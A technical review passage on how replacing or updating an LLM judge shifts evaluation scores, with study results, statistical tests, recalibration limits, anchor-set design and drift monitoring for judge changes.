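Even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can alter verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges two wordings of the same instructions for 880 items. The rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, after allowing for how often each judge disagreed with itself on an identical prompt. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, seems to matter less. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the temperature moved one judge's accuracy measure by at most 0.6 percentage points, while changing the prompt's structure made a difference of more than 5 points in one test. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement with humans depended more on the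 scoring scale than on temperature.

The software that reads the verdicts can change the results too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the first round and the final decision. But the software counted any first-round verdict it couldn't read as a vote for answer A, and did not record how often this happened. Some of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore have come from judges writing readable verdicts in later rounds.

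### A better judge or a different bias

When scores change after a judge model is replaced, it is unclear from the change alone whether the new judge is more accurate or just makes different mistakes. Yang and colleagues call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity.

Suppose an evaluator replaces the judge from the 200-answer example, and the acceptance rate on the same answers falls from 84% to 78%. The table shows two possible explanations.

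| | Old judge | New judge catches more errors | New judge is harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 160 | 152 | 152 | 140 |
| Incorrect answers accepted, of 40 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Acceptance rate | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agreement with experts | 88% | 94% | 82% |

The two new judges have the same acceptance rate, although one is much better than the old judge and the other is worse. A Rogan-Gladen correction that still used the old judge's error rates would estimate the candidate system's accuracy at 69% in both cases, while the true figure is 80%.

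Agreement with experts distinguishes these two cases, but it can miss other changes. A third judge that accepted 144 of the correct answers and 8 of the incorrect ones would agree with the experts on 88% of answers, as the old judge did. Its sensitivity would be 0.90 and its specificity 0.80, so the old correction would be off by about 15 points.

The evaluator can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the model and the prompt have both changed, running the old model with the new prompt shows how much of the difference comes from the prompt. Li tested the monitor in *Who Drifted* on each kind of change separately. One test replaced the expensive judge with a smaller model and kept the prompt, and another kept the model but told it to grade more strictly.

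### Upgrades that did not improve accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared two ways of upgrading a judge, switching to a larger model and switching to a newer release. They used four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, for the first and four successive versions of MiniMax's M2 model for the second. All eight judges graded four datasets, and on three of these they picked the better of two answers.

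The team ran 18 tests between neighbouring sizes or releases of judge models and corrected for the number of tests. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a reliable gain, on two datasets. On one of these, the deliberately tricky LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No two successive MiniMax releases differed by more than 2.2 points, and none of the nine differences was significant even before the correction.

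The releases may have given different verdicts despite their similar accuracy. If a new version corrected 40 of the old one's mistakes and made 40 new ones, its accuracy would be unchanged, but 80 verdicts would differ. If the new mistakes were all in one subject, an evaluator working in that subject would have a worse judge.

The more accurate judges were less affected by the order of the answers, but swapping the answers still changed 14.7% of the verdicts on LLMBar from MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release tested, compared with 32% of those from the smallest Qwen3 model. The most accurate judge also varied by dataset. MiniMax-M2.7 had the highest accuracy on one set of comparisons, and models from two other developers, included for reference, led on the other two.

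### Origin, order and resolution

Accuracy on pairwise comparisons can't show how a judge's numerical scores change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, model the score that judge version $v$ gives to output $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\big).$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of assessments of the output on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights $w_v$ determine how much each criterion counts, $b_v$ is a constant, and $g_v$ converts the total into a score on the judge's scale. A new version of the judge can differ in any of $w_v$, $b_v$ and $g_v$.

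A change in $b_v$ moves all the totals up or down by the same amount, so the outputs keep their order, but more or fewer of them will pass a fixed threshold. If research proposals need a score of at least 7 to pass and the new judge adds half a point to every score, some proposals that used to fail will now pass.

Changing the relative weights of the criteria can change the ranking. Suppose proposal P scores 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal Q scores 5 and 9. With weights of 0.7 for soundness and 0.3 for novelty, P leads by 6.8 to 6.2. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, Q leads by 7.4 to 5.6.

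No formula for converting old scores into new ones can repair this. A third proposal with 6.8 on both criteria would have the same old score as P, but its new score would be 6.8 while P's would be 5.6. Zhang and Yang prove that, for a sufficiently varied set of outputs, a conversion that preserves order exists only if the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones. If that multiple is $c$, the conversion is

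$$h(s) = g_{\text{new}}\Big(c\,\big(g_{\text{old}}^{-1}(s) - b_{\text{old}}\big) + b_{\text{new}}\Big).$$

It recovers the old total from the old score, rescales it and applies the new judge's scale.

If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution. It may still detect that one proposal is better than another but give both a 7. Converting the old scores to match wouldn't help, because the new scores no longer distinguish good proposals from bad ones.

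Evaluators can't observe $z(x)$, so they can recognise the kind of change from the scores but can't measure the weights. This simplified model also assumes that both versions assess each criterion in the same way. When another language model compared the written explanations, most of the larger score changes in two of the three model families came with a different list of defects. The new versions may therefore have read the proposals differently as well as weighting the criteria differently.

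### Three open-weight replacements

Zhang and Yang compared an old and a new version of each of three judge models: Qwen, Gemma and Mistral Small. They used open-weight models so that nothing else could change, and fixed the main analyses before collecting the scores. The judges scored 348 machine-learning research proposals based on conference submissions.

Forty-eight of these formed a fixed anchor set that every version scored. It contained 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary proposals. The rest of the table covers a separate pool of 220 proposals, or 300 for Mistral. Shifts and gaps are in standard deviations. A rank correlation of 1 means both versions put the proposals in the same order.

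| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Average shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| 95% interval for the shift | 0.24 to 0.43 more lenient | 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter | 0.29 to 0.62 more lenient |
| Rank correlation between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
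| Turnover in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Qwen's new version mainly shifted the whole scoring scale. It scored weak, middling and strong proposals more leniently, and it also separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old one did.

Gemma's average score changed little between versions, but its ranking of the proposals changed. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old version on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated weakest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated strongest, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. They seem to be improvements, because Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. An evaluator who saw only the turnover in the rankings might have rejected the judge that agreed most closely with the reviewers on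 soundness.

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score. It had almost stopped distinguishing between proposals, although the average alone would suggest only that it had become more lenient. The software read every score correctly, so a reading error does not explain the change, and the judge's explanations were specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked the new version only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, which the old version did not, so it could still identify problems that its scores no longer reflected.

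Rewording the prompt partly fixed this. On the anchor set, the share of proposals with the most common score fell from 90% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the temperature. Changing the temperature alone made almost no difference. The new version's scores were still much less spread out than the old version's, which hardly changed with the new wording. A prompt that works with one version may therefore fail with the next, even when the model can still do much of the task.

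### How much turnover is ordinary noise

Some of this turnover would have occurred without a new version, because a judge can give different scores on a second run. Zhang and Yang measured this variation by having each version score the pool again.

| Turnover in the top 30% | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, run twice | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| New version, run twice | 29% | 11% | 3% |
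| Reported excess from the replacement | 12 points | 35 points | 14 points |

About two thirds of Qwen's turnover was therefore ordinary noise. Gemma's excess over noise is much larger, but its exact size is uncertain. The reported excess implies a total turnover of about 52%, but the main results give 39%, which would make the excess about 21 points. Mistral's figures don't match either. Its reported excess implies a total of about 34%, but the main results give 59%. In all three families, however, the old and new versions' rankings agreed less with each other than either version's did with its own second run.

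Mistral's figures also depend heavily on how the software breaks ties. If 93% of proposals have the same score, at most 7% can score higher, so most of the top 30% must come from the tied group. Choosing 30% of the proposals at random would give an average turnover of 70%, not far above the observed 59%. The new version's 3% turnover between runs mostly reflects the software breaking the same ties in the same way, rather than consistent scoring.

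Noise also affects what we can conclude when a score conversion fails. Zhang and Yang found that, for both Qwen and Gemma, the best linear conversion removed less than 8% of the spread in score changes across proposals. For Gemma, this is good evidence that the two versions rank the proposals differently, because the score changes were similar when both versions ran again (a correlation of 0.81). For Qwen, the correlation was only 0.25, so most of the remaining spread was probably noise, which no conversion could remove.

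### Are newer judges stricter?

A newer judge can be more lenient than the one it replaces, although people who run automated evaluations often expect it to be harsher. Qwen clearly became more lenient. Mistral's average also became more lenient, though that average may not mean much, and Gemma's slight move towards strictness could be chance. Zhang and Yang's smaller trials with commercial models showed shifts in both directions.

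Sunkavalli's study of essay grading also provides evidence on this, although it aimed to test whether an update can change how harsh a judge is without changing its agreement with humans. The judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Humans had scored the same essays from 0 to 1,000. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

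| Replacement | Change in average score | Correlation with humans | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

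Three of the new judges were stricter and two were more lenient, so newer judges are not always stricter. Claude Sonnet moved in opposite directions in two successive updates. These results don't show which direction is more common, because the models weren't chosen as a representative sample. Sunkavalli used hosted models, so some of the shifts may also come from changes in how the provider ran them.

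When a judge model is replaced, the direction in which scores shift seems to depend partly on the old judge's errors. Old Qwen scored sound proposals too low, and the new version was more lenient. Old Gemma scored flawed proposals too high, and the new version was stricter with them. On the essays, Nova Lite was 148 points harsher than the human scores, and its successor was only 23 points harsher. But an update can also make an existing error worse. Sonnet 4.5 was 56 points too harsh, and Sonnet 4.6 was 189. The correlation with human scores rose slightly in that update, so an evaluator who tracked only correlation would have missed the shift.

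### Does giving both versions the same facts remove the gap?

Two versions might also score a proposal differently because one has more information about the subject. If so, giving both the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang tested this by adding a packet of facts from the proposal to the prompt. A separate language model prepared the packets, which described the proposal without evaluating it. As a control, Zhang and Yang also gave the judges placebo packets of general statements about the field, such as a definition of reinforcement learning.

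For 128 proposals scored by the Qwen and Gemma judges, the real facts closed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations on average, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16. The placebo packets had at least as large an effect, so the small change seems to come from having extra text in the prompt rather than from its content.

This rules out a large effect from basic facts, but not from expert knowledge. The packets covered only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had confirmed. If only one version had the information that a method fails on small datasets, a description of the proposal would rarely supply it to the other.

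A stronger test used short lists of defects based on the reviewers' comments, which covered about 29% of the confirmed flaws. The main result was inconclusive. In an exploratory analysis, the lists reduced the gap by 0.21 standard deviations more than mismatched lists did, but a repeat with the Mistral judges found no such effect. The interval for the repeat, from −0.49 to 0.33, is wide enough to include the earlier result, so the repeat doesn't settle whether the effect is real.

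The mismatched lists, each describing defects in some other proposal, also affected the two versions differently. When Zhang and Yang attached them to sound proposals, old Qwen's scores fell by 0.95 points and new Qwen's by 0.30. An evaluator who has measured how easily authoritative-sounding text misleads one version of a judge can't assume the result holds for the next.

### A different result on code review

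The same models behaved differently when they reviewed code. Zhang and Yang gave all six judges 48 short Python programs, half of them with a deliberate bug. Qwen's shift towards leniency was only 0.08 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. Mistral became 0.79 standard deviations more lenient but kept its resolution. Its most common score made up 31% of its verdicts, and it separated buggy programs from correct ones nearly as well as before. Gemma's improvement in telling good work from bad carried over to code.

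Mistral's collapse was therefore specific to one prompt and one kind of text, the proposals, and not a general property of the new weights. An evaluator who had tested the new version only on code would have missed it. Three replacements, studied mostly on research proposals, can't show how often such a collapse happens.

### Old judges and newer candidate systems

Keeping the same open-weight judge avoids the effects of a new version, but the systems it grades will still change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects judges trained specifically for grading. They trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each judge then had to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model, one correct and one incorrect.

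The table gives accuracy for one of the three training methods on difficult mathematics questions that were not in the training data. A judge had to pick the correct answer in both answer orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Training answers | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | older | 58.5% | 55.3% |
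| | newer | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | none | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| | older | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| | newer | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | none | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| | older | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| | newer | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, which Singh and colleagues attribute to outdated training data. But the judges with no special training also lost 3 to 5 points. For the two smaller judges, the decline was about the same with or without training, so the newer models' answers may have been harder to judge. The 24-billion-parameter judge lost 6 points after training on older answers and 3 without it, which is better evidence that its training had become outdated.

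Training on newer answers raised accuracy on those answers by 4 to 8 points in the table, and by as little as 0.3 points with another training method. The retrained judges' accuracy on older answers stayed about the same, changing by −3 to +2 points. The newer models were also stronger and often larger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their age from that of their ability. The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects and depends more on knowledge.

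Unfamiliar questions could reduce a judge's accuracy more than answers from newer models do. After training on newer models' answers, the 24-billion-parameter judge was right 81% of the time on fresh answers to questions from its training data and 71% of the time on new questions. A calibration set that reused the training questions would have overstated the judge's accuracy on new questions by 10 points.

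## Rechecking a judge cheaply after it changes

Checking a judge again after a change, or revalidation, can take much less work than the first check. An expert's label depends on the answer, not on the judge, so an evaluator who has kept the labelled outputs can run the new judge on them without using any more expert time. Fiedler notes that LangChain and Microsoft already recommend this in their guidance.

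The labels stay valid only as long as the standard stays the same. A new medical guideline or a revised rubric can make a previously correct answer wrong. If the evaluator suspects this has happened, experts can relabel a few dozen stored outputs without seeing the earlier labels. Some verdicts will change anyway because experts aren't perfectly consistent, but changes that mostly go in one direction suggest that the standard has changed.

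### Comparing two judges on the same answers

Suppose a new judge grades the 200 answers from the earlier example. The old judge graded 24 of them incorrectly. The new one grades 14 of those 24 correctly but makes 4 new errors.

| | New judge right | New judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge right | 172 | 4 | 176 |
| Old judge wrong | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

Agreement with the experts rises from 88% to 93%. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, checks whether this could be luck. It uses only the 18 answers on which exactly one judge was right. If the judges were equally accurate, each of those answers would be as likely to favour one judge as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 is

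$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{18}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{18} \approx 0.03.$$

If the two judges had graded separate samples of 200 answers, the same percentages would have given a p-value of about 0.09. Pairing makes the comparison more sensitive because both judges grade the same easy and hard answers.

The evaluator should also run the test separately on correct and incorrect answers. Suppose 12 of the 14 fixes are wrong answers that the old judge accepted, and all 4 new errors are correct answers that the new judge rejects. Specificity then rises from 0.60 to 0.90, a clear gain (12 fixes, no new errors, p = 0.0005). Sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.94, which could easily be chance (2 fixes, 4 new errors, p = 0.69).

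Even a better judge needs new error corrections. The new judge accepts 77% of the 200 answers, and correcting that figure with the old judge's error rates would give an estimated accuracy of 67%, when the true accuracy is 80%. Confidence thresholds also need recalculating, because a score of 0.80 may mean different things from different models. The stored labels are enough to redo both calculations, at least for outputs like the stored ones.

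### New errors behind a better average

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested successive versions of six lines of models on passages that people had already graded from 0 to 3 for relevance to search queries. One prompt asked for the grade directly, and the other used a rubric of questions that the passage should answer. The table shows how often each version matched the human grade exactly, averaged over two datasets, and how many passages went from a right grade to a wrong one between versions.

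| Replacement | Prompt | Exact matches | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → 3.5 | direct | 53% → 58% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 | direct | 48% → 49% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | direct | 58% → 37% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | rubric | 45% → 48% | 11.5% |

The paper describes the last column as a share of the old version's correct grades, but the figures add up only as shares of all passages. With the direct prompt, GPT-5 Mini therefore misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. With the rubric, switching to GPT-5 Mini slightly improved accuracy, so an evaluator has to recheck the new judge against the stored labels using the prompt that will be in use.

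Some of the smaller figures may be noise. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that overall accuracy hardly varied, but they don't report how many individual grades changed between runs.

Reading the new errors can suggest how to fix them. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the errors that newer Gemini Flash versions had introduced, and checked 50 of its classifications themselves. With the rubric prompt, in 18% of these errors, the judge's reasoning was sound but its final score contradicted it. Calculating the score differently might prevent many errors of this kind.

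### A compatibility test of about 200 calls

Counting errors works well for pass/fail verdicts. Numerical scores can also become coarser, rank outputs differently, or all shift up or down, and Zhang and Yang propose a short test for these changes. Both versions of the judge score an anchor set of sound, flawed and ordinary outputs before the new version scores anything that matters. The evaluator then makes three checks in a fixed order.

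| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
| Order | The versions' rankings agree less with each other than either version's does with its own second run | Rescore the outputs, or keep the old judge |
| Origin | The versions disagree on whether more than 10% of anchors pass | Recalibrate the scores |

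The first check is resolution, or whether the judge still gives different scores to outputs of different quality, because a judge that gives nearly everything a 7 has no meaningful ranking to check. The ranking check comes next, before the check for a shift in the scale's origin, because recalibration can correct a shift but can't repair a changed ranking.

Counting the different grades a judge uses is a poor substitute for the resolution check, because the count includes grades the judge almost never gives. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), every judge used at least seven grades, but some of those grades almost never occurred. A pass/fail judge needs a different check, Youden's J, because one of its two verdicts will always make up at least half of the total.

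#### Trials on GPT and DeepSeek judges

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing results from their open-weight judges, so two later trials with hosted models were a fairer test. Each model scored the same 48 research proposals three times, so each pair of models took 288 calls. Shifts and gaps are in standard deviations.

| | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 0.45 stricter | 0.42 more lenient |
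| 95% interval | 0.32 to 0.57 | 0.25 to 0.60 |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 3.52 → 3.11 | 1.78 → 2.12 |
| Pass/fail disagreement | 12.5% | 16.7% |

Both new judges kept their resolution, and both pairs exceeded the 10% limit on disagreement, so Zhang and Yang concluded that the scores needed recalibrating. But they applied only the resolution and origin checks. The two GPT versions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with each other, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between repeat runs of the same version. Under the test's rule, this was a change of order, which requires rescoring instead of recalibrating. Zhang and Yang report no repeat-run figures for DeepSeek, so readers can't apply the order check to that pair.

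The order check may be too strict. All three open-weight replacements failed it too, including Qwen's, which Zhang and Yang treat mainly as a shift of the whole scale. Without some tolerance, the test would rarely lead to recalibration. An evaluator could decide beforehand how much extra turnover to accept. In a larger set of 220 proposals, 27% of the top 30% changed between the GPT versions and 18% changed between two runs of the new one, so the replacement accounted for about 9 points. A new judge can also fail the order check without being worse, as Gemma 4's closer agreement with human reviewers showed.

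#### How many anchors are enough

In Zhang and Yang's simulations, about 24 anchors were enough to check a judge that was working normally. For Qwen and Gemma, samples of 16 to 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as all 48 at least 94% of the time. Diagnosing the collapsed Mistral judge took 40 or more anchors if the evaluator looked only at the score gap between sound and flawed anchors. When the evaluator also checked for identical scores, every sample of 32 anchors was enough to identify the collapse.

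The sample must include both sound and flawed outputs. When the simulation picked eight anchors at random, 62% of the samples contained only one kind, which made the gap impossible to calculate. Results close to a threshold also need more data. For the GPT pair, disagreement was 12.5% against a limit of 10%, and small samples matched the full diagnosis only about 70% of the time.

A set of 24 anchors can reveal a collapse in the judge's performance, but it is too small to establish error rates. If six of the anchors are flawed and the judge rejects all six, the 95% upper bound on the share of flawed outputs it misses is still 39%.

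### What recalibration can repair

Monotone recalibration converts old scores to the new judge's scale without reversing the order of any two outputs. It can therefore correct a shifted average or a pass mark that has become too easy or too hard to reach. On the 220 proposals, the two GPT versions differed on 33% of pass/fail decisions. A conversion fitted on the anchors reduced this to 19%.

The same conversion had no effect on which proposals made the top 30%, and no monotone conversion could have.

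Recalibration worked much less well for Gemma than for Qwen. Zhang and Yang fitted simple linear conversions on random samples of 80 proposals and tested them on the rest. The typical conversion removed 81% of the difference in Qwen's average score but only 25% of the difference in Gemma's. For individual proposals, conversions fitted on 40 anchors predicted Gemma 4's scores less accurately than the unconverted old scores did.

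Because a conversion aims to match the new judge's scores, a good one also reproduces that judge's mistakes. To measure how good a candidate system is, an evaluator should instead correct each judge version's scores against expert labels. For comparisons over time, rescoring the stored outputs with the new judge is usually simpler than converting their old scores, because it needs only judge calls.

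### Has the judge changed or the system?

All of these checks depend on the evaluator knowing that the judge has changed. If a provider alters a hosted judge without notice, the evaluator may see only a fall in a candidate system's scores, which could also mean that the system has got worse. Li added a second set of e-values to the monitor described earlier so that it can distinguish a changed judge from a worse system.

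Before monitoring starts, the evaluator stores a set of human-labeled answers, called anchors. After every few new answers, the current judge re-scores one anchor, picked at random. Because the anchors are fixed, a decline in the candidate system can't affect them. If the usual gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

With $y$ for the judge's score and $h$ for the human label, both from 0 to 1, the monitor tracks the rescaled gap

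$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

and compares it with $g_0$, the original judge's average gap over all the anchors. To detect a harsher judge, each re-scored anchor multiplies an imaginary stake by

$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g).$$

A second stake, with the sign reversed, detects whether the judge has become more lenient. Testing five criteria in both directions takes ten stakes, so limiting the overall risk of a false alarm to 10% requires a threshold of 10/0.1 = 100 for each stake.

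Suppose $g_0$ is 0.5 and the judge's scores all drop by 0.15, which lowers $g$ to 0.425. With $\lambda = 2$, the largest bet allowed here, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.15, and the alarm goes off after 33 anchors. If the judge re-scores one anchor after every five answers, 33 anchors take 165 answers. Real scores vary more from anchor to anchor, so detection is slower.

#### The guard window

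A changed judge also distorts the scores of new answers, so the main alarm may go off before the anchor alarm. Li therefore makes the evaluator wait. With a guard window of 300, if the main alarm goes off at answer 600, the evaluator watches for an anchor alarm up to answer 900. If the anchor alarm has gone off by then, the evaluator concludes that the judge changed, and otherwise that the system did.

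Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers in which the judge changed after answer 300. After every five answers, the judge re-scored one of 200 anchors. One test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. Another kept the model but told it to grade more strictly. The table shows how often the monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause on HelpSteer2 and on a set of summaries.

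| Change to the judge | Guard window | HelpSteer2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 300 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Attribution was easier with the new model because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly make the system look worse. In two of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs, the alarm also seems to have come before the change, by luck. The stricter prompt is the better test because it lowered the scores of new answers too. In all ten HelpSteer2 runs that went wrong with the longest window, the change was wrongly attributed to the system.

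In half of the stricter-prompt runs, the candidate system had also got worse, but the rule still reports only the change in the judge. Li designed it this way because a changed judge's scores are poor evidence about the system. After such an alarm, the evaluator should revalidate the judge and then rescore the recent answers, or a real decline in the system could go unnoticed.

The monitor needs enough anchor scores to detect a change in the judge. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 answers, it detected the new model in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by a larger amount, the monitor with the same sparse anchors wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs. The fuller set-up cost about 64% as much as running the expensive judge on every answer, and the anchors accounted for less than a third of that.

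Li also tested a simpler method, which ran an ordinary z-test on recent anchor scores at the 5% level after every new score. It raised a false alarm in 75% of HelpSteer2 streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the e-values.

Because the monitor tracks average gaps, it could miss a judge that became stricter with weak answers and more lenient with strong ones, as Gemma did. Periodically running the resolution and order checks on the anchor scores would help detect this. The monitor also pools all topics, which makes a change confined to one subject harder to detect. Separate anchors for important subjects would help with that.

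### How anchor sets go wrong

**Poor choice of outputs.** Anchors that are all obviously good or obviously bad reveal little. Old Gemma gave all 24 anchors used to fit its first conversion scores between 6 and 8. That range was too narrow to show how its scale related to Gemma 4's, and the conversion made the difference in average scores much larger. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in pairwise grading, where an "anchor" is a model that every other model is compared with. The strongest model tried, OpenAI's o3, beat every rival on about 500 of 750 prompts, so comparisons on those prompts couldn't separate the rivals. An anchor set should include borderline outputs.

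Even a varied set of anchors can give too large or too small an estimate of a shift. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's anchors but 0.11 on the larger pool, while GPT's was 0.45 on the anchors but 0.73 on the pool.

**Leakage into training data.** The anchors, or discussions of them, may be in a new model's training data. The model could then judge them better than it judges new outputs. Zhang and Yang tested their judges for recognition by asking for the title of the paper behind each proposal. New Qwen recognised 29% of the proposals and old Qwen 12%. The two versions' scores differed more on recognised proposals, but these were also older and more highly rated, so recognition may not be the reason. Asking a judge only whether it has seen a text is unreliable. For 36% of the proposals, Gemma 3 claimed to recognise the paper but could not give the right title.

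Keeping the labels private helps, as does adding outputs written after the new model's training data ended. In Zhang and Yang's study, the average shifts were in the same direction for such recent proposals and older ones, which suggests that leakage didn't cause the shifts.

An evaluator who adjusts the prompt until the judge scores well on the anchors will overestimate the judge's accuracy. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 88%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best would score about 92% on 200 anchors by luck. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but the chosen prompt's score would still tend to be too high.

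Evaluators can avoid this by tuning on some labels and checking on others. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 expert-labelled samples for tuning and another 10 for checking. Agreement on those 10 rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Separating the two sets was right, but 10 samples are too few to rule out luck. A checking set also becomes less reliable if the evaluator retunes the judge and reuses the set after each disappointing result.

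A stored set of outputs can become outdated as candidate systems improve, because their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot than those in the set. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on older models' answers were less accurate on newer models' answers. Even without such training, a new judge might have a specificity of 0.90 on the stored answers and a much lower one on current answers, so a correction based on the stored answers would be wrong.

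At regular intervals, the evaluator can replace part of the anchor set, for example a quarter, with newly labelled outputs. It is best to do this while the judge stays the same, because if both change together, the evaluator can't tell which caused a difference in the results.

### Pinned versions and overlap periods

Pinning a judge means fixing its version so that it changes only when the evaluator decides to change it. The evaluator uses a dated model name where one exists and keeps the prompt, the settings and the software that reads the verdicts unchanged. The model name isn't enough with a service that sends requests to several providers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* points out that different providers may run the same model at different numerical precision, and that the service may switch between them without notice. It recommends fixing the provider, turning off automatic switching,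 recording which provider answered each call, and repeating any call that went to a different one.

Pinning a hosted model only postpones the change. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model (*Model deprecations*). On September 30, 2026, it announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30. Settings can also be removed. The API version of October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, so an evaluator who had fixed the judge's temperature at 0 would have to drop that setting.

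#### Running both judges together

The notice period gives the evaluator time to run both judges on the same current outputs. Anthropic advises testing replacements well before the retirement date. Running both judges requires extra judge calls but no expert time, and it shows where expert labels would help most in comparing them.

Suppose both judges grade 1,000 current answers and give different pass/fail verdicts on 90. Exactly one judge is right about each of those 90. Experts label a random 40 of them and find that the new judge is right on 31 and the old one on 9. The estimated gain in accuracy is

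$$\frac{90}{1000} \times \frac{31 - 9}{40} \approx 5 \text{ percentage points},$$

with a margin of about 2.5 points either way. A random 40 of the 1,000 answers would have included only three or four disagreements, too few to show which judge was better.

Labeling only the outputs on which the old and new judges disagree misses the errors they share. The evaluator also needs to label a small random sample of all current outputs, to check whether the error rate measured on the stored answers still holds. For the new judge, that rate was 7%. If it still held, the chance of finding eight or more judge errors in 50 newly labeled outputs would be about 2%. If it had risen to 20%, the chance would be 81%. Eight or more errors would therefore be a good reason to stop relying on the stored set and collect more labels.

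Fewer than eight errors would rule out only a large rise in the error rate. In either case, the evaluator can use the 50 labels with PPI++ to correct the new judge's scores on current outputs, then add them to the anchor set for the next judge replacement.
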